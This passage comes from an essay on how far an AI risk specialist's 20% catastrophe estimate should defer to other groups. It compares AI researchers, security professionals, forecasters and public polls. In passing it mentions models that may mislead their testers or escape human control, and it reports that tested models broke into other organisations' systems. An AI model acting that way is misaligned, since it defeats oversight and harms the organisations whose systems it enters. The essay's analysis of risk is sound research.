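Specialists have an interest in the risk being large, because that makes their work important and helps to fund it. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect, and he mentions researchers who exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. The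 people who build and sell AI have a financial interest in the risk being small, and their interest is often much larger than the specialists'.

Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check. Astronomers who repeatedly get such predictions right show that they know something special, and outsiders can then reasonably trust the students they train. AI risk specialists have no such record on their central claim. Their claims about how AI systems behave, such as whether more capable models will mislead the people testing them, can be checked much sooner. If those claims keep proving accurate, outsiders will have good reason to trust the specialists about AI systems,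 but less reason to trust them about what governments and companies would do in a crisis, which also affects the 20% estimate.

### Whether forecasting catastrophe is the specialists' own field

The argument in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) would add to this last difficulty. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgment in another without the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist and double Nobel laureate, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested the treatments and found that they didn't work.

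Trespassing is hardest to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also a hybridized question. An engineer may know how a model could deceive its operators, but to estimate the probability of human extinction she also has to judge how quickly companies would notice, whether governments would respond, whether rival states would cooperate and how well people recover from disasters. Those are questions for economists, political scientists and historians, and combining the answers into a single number takes forecasting skill.

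Specialists could reply that a field is a set of questions, as Ballantyne defines it, and that theirs is the set concerning AI catastrophe. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* similarly asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. But Ballantyne also requires an expert to have enough evidence and skill to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and nobody acquires those by naming a field. He allows that experts can be wrong. Newton, for example, was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken. The objection is therefore that specialists may lack some of the competence their question requires, and showing this wouldn't require showing that their estimate is wrong.

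Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question outside one's competence, which can be entirely proper, from holding confident opinions about it. A specialist may therefore study the whole path to catastrophe, just as the philosopher Al Mele learned enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers recognise, but only if the trespasser has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. A specialist who consulted political scientists and skilled forecasters about the later steps of her argument would meet this condition better than one who relied on colleagues.

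The trespassing objection gives little support to the public's low ranking of AI. Voters lack the specialists' knowledge of AI, and most also lack the other skills needed to estimate the risk, so a voter who confidently dismissed it would be at least as far outside his competence. The objection reduces the specialist's advantage over the voter, and it gives the specialist a reason to listen to experts in neighbouring fields.

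### Parapsychologists could say the same

A parapsychologist, who studies supposed abilities such as telepathy, could use all four arguments. He could say that most of his critics aren't his peers because they have never read his experiments, and that their scoffing is uninformative because telepathy sounds absurd and people would scoff at it even if it existed. He could insist that his data still count when others disagree with him. He could also say that universities and journals punish anyone who takes the subject seriously, so their rejection is evidence only of their bad incentives. If these arguments entitle the AI risk specialist to keep her 20% estimate, they seem to entitle him to keep his belief in telepathy. Any closed group could use them, and the first argument would be easier to make if outsiders had little interest in studying the group's doctrines.

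People who already think a parapsychologist is wrong can easily dismiss him. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses their claims because he doesn't consider those skills a reliable method. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong post, quotes this passage and argues that it is unconvincing unless the reader already believes astrology has nothing useful to offer. Critics could dismiss religion or critical theory on the same grounds, and many would dismiss AI risk that way. An AI risk specialist can't answer them by citing her years of study, because astrologers study for years too.

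Specialists need evidence that people outside their group can check, and successful predictions are the clearest kind. If telepathy were real, independent laboratories should be able to demonstrate it under strict controls, and they have not reliably done so. AI risk specialists can make predictions about existing systems, and others can test them, including companies that would prefer the predictions to fail.

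Persuading outsiders is also evidence for the specialists' view, if the outsiders could have found a flaw in the argument. Goldman explains that a person's agreement adds support only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that one specialist's worry is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If a follower would repeat the worry 80% of the time in either case, his agreement adds nothing, and the evidence still favours danger by three to one. Now suppose that a critical listener would agree 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 40% of the time if it were not. His agreement doubles the strength of the evidence to six to one.

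The arguments for AI risk have persuaded some researchers who had the knowledge to find technical mistakes in them and little obvious reason to welcome their conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began warning publicly of catastrophic risk in 2023, long after they had made their names in a field that mostly ignored it. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, knows the same arguments and disagrees. An honest count of such researchers has to include him and others who reject the arguments, as well as those who were persuaded.

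These two tests distinguish the specialist from the parapsychologist, but they support some parts of the specialist's estimate better than others. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is evidence that the danger is serious, but not for 20% in particular. Accurate predictions about how models behave support her view that advanced systems could escape human control, but her assumptions about whether people would recover from the damage have not passed a comparable test.

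## The case for moving toward other informed groups instead of the public

The opinions of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are useful to an outsider because they could have found a technical flaw in the arguments for AI risk and hadn't built their careers on those arguments. The middle position applies the same two criteria to groups. On this view, if the specialist with the 20% estimate should defer to anyone, she should defer to broad elites, who have relevant knowledge and didn't choose their work out of fear of AI.

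Beckstead's elite common sense and Lewis's rule about peers and superiors both support moving toward other informed groups. This is also practical because several of these groups have given percentages that a specialist can compare with her own.

### Why the choice of group decides the answer

Two groups can give answers about ten times apart to nearly the same question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the question, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band. Some of the gap comes from differences between the surveys, since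 the event survey offered bands instead of a free choice of number, changed the wording slightly and took place more than two years later, when AI systems were more capable. The audience had also chosen to attend, which may also have contributed to the gap.

Our specialist would move down to 12.5% if she averaged her 20% with the researchers' median, and up to 35% if she averaged it with the middle of the audience's band. Few people would recommend the audience as a guide, but under Christensen's independence principle she can't reject it just because its number seems too high. She has to choose advisers by features she can check without using her own view of the risk: what they know, how they came to be in the group, what they stand to gain and how their past forecasts turned out.

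Those features don't single out one group, because different groups know about different parts of the question. AI researchers know most about whether engineers can keep an advanced system under control. National security professionals know more about how governments behave under pressure, and superforecasters are practised at turning incomplete evidence into a percentage. A specialist who thinks the technical problem is the hard part will favor AI researchers, while one who expects people to contain any technical failure will favor national security professionals. Her existing opinion can therefore influence which group she trusts, even if she never looks at its estimates.

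The groups have also answered different questions. Some surveys asked about human extinction, others about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or ten million people, or a financial loss of $100 billion. Milder events are more likely, so a group that gives a 20% chance of a very costly accident may put the chance of extinction far below another group's 5%.

### AI researchers: a probability and a worry

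AI Impacts asked researchers its question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

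The event in this question is close to existential catastrophe as the specialist understands it, and the question has no deadline, so the result is the easiest to compare with her 20%. How far it should move her depends on which average she uses. The median describes a typical researcher and gives her a reason to move toward 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities, and it would barely change her estimate. Lewis's oak-tree rule uses the unweighted mean of everyone's credences. But people who answer carelessly, or who write 50% to mean they have no idea, can easily distort a mean, so I would trust it less for a survey that most recipients didn't answer.

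The researchers' answers also vary with wording. In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. The risk figures look steadier, since the mean across the three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question alone. That consistency doesn't make them accurate, because the researchers are still guessing about an unprecedented event.

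*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on a preprint website and analysed 4,260 responses, collected from June 20 to July 22, 2024. About three-quarters came from people whose jobs mostly involved AI. The team sorted the 3,718 answers to this question by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%.

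These two surveys don't contradict each other, because 3.4% is a share of researchers and the median of 10% is a probability. The London team's question also counted only first choices, as Cygnal's question to voters apparently did, so researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% may still name misinformation as their first choice. Both surveys sampled people who publish AI research, less than a year apart, so some respondents may have answered both.

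The categories also understate the concern. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% were about humans losing agency. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason, though she still considers such fears a small part of what researchers worry about. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers. Existential risk or alignment worried 5% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

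The survey weakens one explanation of the voters' ranking, that the public rarely mentions losing control of AI because it knows little about the subject. If that were the reason, people who know a great deal should mention loss of control much more. The London team's respondents, 71% of whom had doctorates, chose the same three leading harms from a list as the British public had: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. A specialist can still say that most AI researchers have never studied catastrophic risk in particular, but she can't say that everyone who understands the technology puts that risk first.

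The researchers are more positive about AI than the public is. In the London survey, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of British adults. But a person can expect large benefits and also fear a small chance of disaster, so these figures don't imply that the researchers would give a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

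O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey on principle, arguing that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided they are, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's leader wrote to answer critics, attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings and suggests that brief descriptions of the method may have contributed to them. The objection about privileged knowledge is right, since an engineer's training doesn't include forecasting extinction, but it applies to everyone who gives such a probability, including the specialist. Asking researchers about their worries instead would avoid the problem, but it wouldn't answer the specialist's question.

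Both samples may also be skewed, because about 90% of the people AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and an even larger share of those the London team invited didn't finish its survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and who may therefore expect powerful AI sooner. The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and researchers at those companies may hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical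 than company researchers that it would lead to explosively fast improvement in AI.

Nearly all of these answers predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A newer poll is too small to show whether researchers have changed their minds. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI that could improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

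### National security professionals and business leaders

National security professionals have spent their careers on dangers other than AI, and some have managed real crises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a 70-question survey of these professionals, including former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

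If 40% gave at least 5%, the median was below 5%. Extinction is far more extreme than ten million deaths, so the typical respondent presumably thinks extinction by 2050 is even less likely. The specialist's 20% is higher partly because her estimate has no deadline, but this group's estimates are probably still well below hers.

However, a third of respondents in the same survey expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Many of them must think either that such a loss of control wouldn't kill millions or that it might involve a single system doing limited damage. But an existential catastrophe needn't kill anyone. Whether the professionals disagree with the specialist therefore depends on how much control they expected humans to lose, which we can't tell from the 5% question.

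The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A sponsor with a cause might influence which questions a survey asks and which results lead the press release. This release opens with the finding that a majority thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing American leadership in AI. Most respondents still put the risk below 5%, and that figure is more credible because an alarmed sponsor would not want it.

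Business and policy leaders have given only a ranking. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, the World Economic Forum asked about 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society to rate how severe 33 risks would be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The same people gave both ratings, so knowledge and temperament can't explain the difference between the two rankings. They apparently expect the serious harm from AI to come some years from now. The AI item also excludes some harms that AI makes easier, such as misinformation, which was listed separately and came second over two years.

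These leaders can't give the specialist a number to average with hers. But if someone had asked them only about the next two years, they would have ranked AI lower than American voters did, and a reader might have concluded that business leaders dismissed the danger.

### A Delphi panel made up of specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led partly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seems at first to be another source of outside opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the AI risks they knew about. Assuming governments and companies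 carried on as they were, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", which covers systems able to deceive people or help build weapons.

That figure almost matches the specialist's 20%, but the two are barely comparable. A catastrophic outcome here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similar damage to things such as democracy, so one very bad cyberattack might be enough. The panel's estimate also fell from 21.5% to 12% when experts assumed that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

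The panellists also fail the middle position's test. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant role, such as work at an AI safety or governance organisation, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues describe them as "AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". They add that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others, and that panellists rated only risks in their own areas, where concern may be greatest. A specialist who treated the panel as independent support for her estimate would be counting her colleagues' views twice.

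The study still provides some evidence about how specialists think, because it collected both severity estimates and participants' three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by estimated severity. The two rankings come from somewhat different groups, since everyone named concerns but only those with relevant knowledge estimated severity.

### Forecasters in 2026 and in 2022

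The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years, with separate questions for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

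| Median AI expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A specialist who wants a single number has to decide how likely each world is. If she thought the two equally likely and ignored everything in between, she would get about 6% by 2100. The panel's own opinion on this is harder to use than it looks. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, pointed out that the institute had asked respondents what share of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as closest to reality. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario hasn't necessarily given that scenario a 30% chance. The commenter was less sure of this second point, but the institute agreed to correct how it had reported the answers.

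The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The public's figure is a credence, so here ordinary people really do think harm from AI is less likely than informed people do. Superforecasters also thought such a disaster more likely than AI experts did, so their low estimates of extinction can't be due to an assumption that AI is harmless.

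Those low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts up to the year 2100, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's extinction estimate as roughly 3%, which is the AI experts' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

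Months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, did little to close the gap, and a later project pairing sceptics with worried experts also left them far apart. The specialist's 20% is therefore about fifty times too high if she follows the superforecasters, but about seven times too high if she follows the AI experts. Both comparisons use estimates of extinction alone, so they exaggerate the disagreement if much of her 20% is the chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

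### Whether wrong forecasts of AI progress weaken the estimates of risk

The tournament also asked about nearer events, so that people could check the forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored four questions about AI: results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did better than most participants expected on all four. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

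One answer is that these errors should make us trust the low estimates less. Anyone who expects AI to stay weak for decades has little reason to fear a takeover this century, so an error about progress carries over into the estimate of risk. The effect might be large, since the median expert on the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress (10% versus 2%). These figures are close to the 2022 estimates for the same kind of event, which were 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The people and the dates differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the two groups in 2022 had disagreed mainly about the speed of progress.

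One reply is that forecasting test scores and forecasting mass death require different skills. A superforecaster can be badly wrong about when a machine will solve olympiad problems and still be right that companies notice dangerous behaviour, that governments step in and that killing most of humanity is very hard. The superforecasters were also about as accurate as the experts across all the near-term questions that the institute could score. One could even argue that the surprise is reassuring, since abilities that forecasters had expected much later have arrived without a catastrophe. I don't find this argument strong, because the specialists fear systems more capable than any that existed when the institute did its scoring.

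The errors seem to be a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure, but they don't bring it near the specialist's. If all the superforecasters had assumed slow progress and now expected rapid progress, their figure would be multiplied by five, from 0.38% to 1.9%. The rest of the difference would have to come from different expectations about what happens after powerful AI exists, and nobody has yet scored a forecast about that.

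### What the groups' disagreement leaves the specialist to decide

| Group | When they answered | What they estimated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI researchers, in O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Their single greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
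| National security professionals, in Institute for Security and Technology | Published September 2026 | At least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% gave 5% or more |
| AI risk specialists, in Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar harm, by 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| AI experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
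| Superforecasters, in the 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, in the 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |

None of these groups is fully neutral. AI researchers may find it hard to believe that their life's work could end in disaster, and some earn their living from companies that sell AI. In the London survey, researchers employed by firms were more likely than the others to say the public worries too much about AI. National security professionals may be quicker to imagine a hostile state misusing AI than a system nobody controls, and 72% of them put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. Superforecasters have the least at stake, but they get almost no feedback on forecasts of rare disasters decades away.

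A specialist who takes the middle position can make her estimate less arbitrary by dividing it into steps and using each group for what it knows. She could rely on AI researchers for the chance that engineers lose control of an advanced system, on security professionals for the chance that governments fail to contain it, and on superforecasters to check whether she has combined the steps sensibly. She would have to ask some of these questions herself, because the surveys so far mostly give one overall figure from each group.

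If she has to use the existing figures, the researchers' median of 10% comes from the question closest to hers, and the estimates from forecasters and security professionals suggest that she should consider going lower. Every one of these groups that estimated the probability of mass death or extinction gave a typical figure below 20%, including the AI experts who assumed rapid progress. That is a better reason for her to lower her estimate than the voters' ranking. A specialist whose 20% is mostly the risk that humanity survives but is permanently disempowered has less reason to lower it, because only AI Impacts asked about that outcome.

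## Whether a low ranking means that people think the risk unlikely

Some of the calculations above only assumed that the public's estimate was 2%. When pollsters have asked Americans directly about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, a large minority have called it likely, and in one survey the typical answer was close to the specialist's 20%. Americans can believe this and still rank AI eleventh, because a ranking depends on much more than probability. The stated probabilities need checking too, since many respondents may never have thought about the question before.

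### What goes into a ranking besides probability

A voter deciding how much an issue matters to her may consider how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it would come, whether it would affect her household and whether the government could do anything about it. Her values also affect her answer. Only the first of these factors is an estimate of probability.

Suppose a voter called Maria agrees with our specialist that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%. She scores each of her four worries by multiplying four numbers: its probability, how badly it would hurt her household (from 0 to 100), a weight for how soon it would come, and the chance that the government she votes for would prevent it.

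| Maria's worry | Probability | Harm to her household | Weight for nearness | Chance that government prevents it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | 0.6 | 25 | 1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Food prices | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.85 |
| Burglary | 0.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

AI comes last in Maria's ranking, although she thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as a burglary and far worse. It would stay last if she gave catastrophe any probability below 80%, because her low numbers for nearness and government outweigh the enormous harm. A pollster who saw only her ranking couldn't tell whether she put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or three in four.

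Suppose that the specialist agrees with Maria about the other three worries and about the 20%. The specialist expects dangerous systems within about ten years, so she gives nearness a weight of 0.8, and she thinks the government has a 0.3 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Her score for AI is 4.8, which puts AI first. She and Maria disagree about timing and politics, but a poll of their priorities would make them appear to disagree about the danger.

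Real voters don't multiply like this. Some probably focus on the most pressing problem and never compare the rest, which would make the lower half of their ranking even less informative.

Polls suggest that many Americans resemble Maria in at least two ways. The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring and found that 61% expected AI to affect society "a lot", while only 19% expected it to affect their own lives that much. Likewise, 46% thought its effects on society would be negative, but only 28% thought so about its effects on themselves. Extinction would affect everyone, so most respondents were presumably thinking of jobs and everyday uses of AI. They may well think of the same things when a pollster lists "AI" among other issues.

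Voters also see little difference between the parties on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, from shortly before the midterm elections. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they don't seem indifferent. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Pew asked how important each issue was to people's vote, and an issue on which the candidates look alike can't help anyone choose. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the article, recalled the killer robots in *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

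AI's rank also varies with the question outside the election polls. In April 2026 Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults what they feared. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and harm to the economy ranked seventh. Gizmodo describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more over the year than that of any other issue. Respondents were apparently judging a specific harm in the first survey and a broad political topic in the second.

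### The earlier polls

In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities found a gap between how people rank AI as an extinction risk and how probable they think it is. It asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last with 4%, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic.

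In the same survey, 22% thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. At least four in five of those people must have chosen another cause as the most likely. These answers are consistent because people could choose only one cause as the most likely. Someone who gave nuclear war a 30% chance and AI a 20% chance would have chosen nuclear war.

Answers also depended on the time limit, with 9% considering extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within 50. A voter who expects the danger in 2060 has less reason to rank it highly in a midterm election.

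*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports another of the think tank's American surveys, which asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%. The specialist's 20% is a little above the median but about twenty times the most common answer, so how far she disagrees with the public depends on which respondents she compares herself with. Her 20% also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some respondents who gave 15% for extinction might have gone above her figure if the question had included that too.

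### Polls from 2025 and 2026

More recent polls have found the same gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

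Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that warnings of extinction haven't done so because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unrelated to their own experience. Avoiding reminders of death or lacking a personal connection to the danger could push AI down a list without changing how likely someone thought a catastrophe was. But people who underestimate exponential growth, and so expect AI to improve slowly, will probably also think a catastrophe less likely. The same researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. These results are evidence of what moves people to act, but they don't show what people believe about the risk.

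The most useful poll asked the same people how likely AI was to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that the magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their top two issues.

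These three figures allow a rough test of whether people's rankings reflect their beliefs about the risk. Among all voters, 27% think extinction from AI is likely. Of every 100 voters, 94 leave AI out of their top two issues, and 25 of those 94 think extinction is likely, which is also about 27%. Rounding in the published figures could change this result by only about a percentage point. In this poll, then, we learn almost nothing about whether a voter thinks extinction is likely from the fact that she left AI out of her top two issues.

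A finer ranking might reveal more, since only 6% of voters put AI in their top two and many others may have placed it third or fourth. "Likely" is also a coarse measure. It can't distinguish a voter who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten from one who puts it at one in a million, although the specialist disagrees much more with the second. But a low ranking shows that people think the risk unlikely only if the two go together, and in the poll that measured both, a low ranking didn't go with a low probability.

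Extinction still comes last when a question asks only about AI's dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results of an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos. A third of Americans (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people becoming unable to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality. This ordering is close to a judgment of how likely each danger is, and it seems reasonable, because AI had already hacked real companies but had not caused human extinction. A specialist would probably put the five in a similar order, and could rank extinction last while still giving it a 20% chance.

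Other polls from the autumn produced larger shares, partly because their wording was easier to agree with. *Politico* and Public First questioned 2,064 American adults from September 13 to 15. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds the three groups together, including those who chose "moderate". In an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. A person who believes that something could happen may give it any probability above zero, so these majorities don't show how many people share a specialist's estimate.

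### How far to trust the stated probabilities

If the ranking doesn't measure how likely people think the risk is, percentages and likelihood ratings look like the natural replacement, but they have problems too. The shares below show how much people's answers depend on the question asked.

| What respondents said about AI | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 4% |
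| It is one of the three likeliest causes (unprompted) | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| It is one of up to three likeliest causes (from a list) | YouGov (2025), US | 16% |
| Extinction is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction is likely | Jain, US voters, 2026 | 27% |
| There is a high risk of extinction | The Pulse of NH, US, 2026 | 33% |
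| There is at least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | Blaze Media, US, 2026 | 63% |

The dates and countries differ, so wording doesn't account for the whole spread. But Rethink Priorities got both 4% and 22% from the same people in one survey. The polls in which 33% saw a high risk and 63% saw at least a moderate one took place within weeks of each other, so a change in opinion can hardly explain the gap. In the *Politico* poll, 37% chose one of the top two answers, which is close to the 33%. Americans seem to have been fairly consistent in the autumn of 2026, and the headlines varied because pollsters and reporters used different cutoffs.

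Prompting also affects how many people name AI. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Most people who wrote their own answers gave three, while those choosing from the list seem to have picked about two on average, which should have lowered AI's share in the YouGov poll. Climate change's share was lower there, at 38%, but AI's was almost twice as high.

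Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, and that others do think of it but worry about looking silly. If people hadn't considered AI, their prompted answers are first reactions and deserve little weight, but if they were embarrassed, the open question understates a belief they already held. Rethink Priorities looked for embarrassment in 2023 by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could reflect some reluctance to admit the belief, but people may also overestimate how worried everyone else is.

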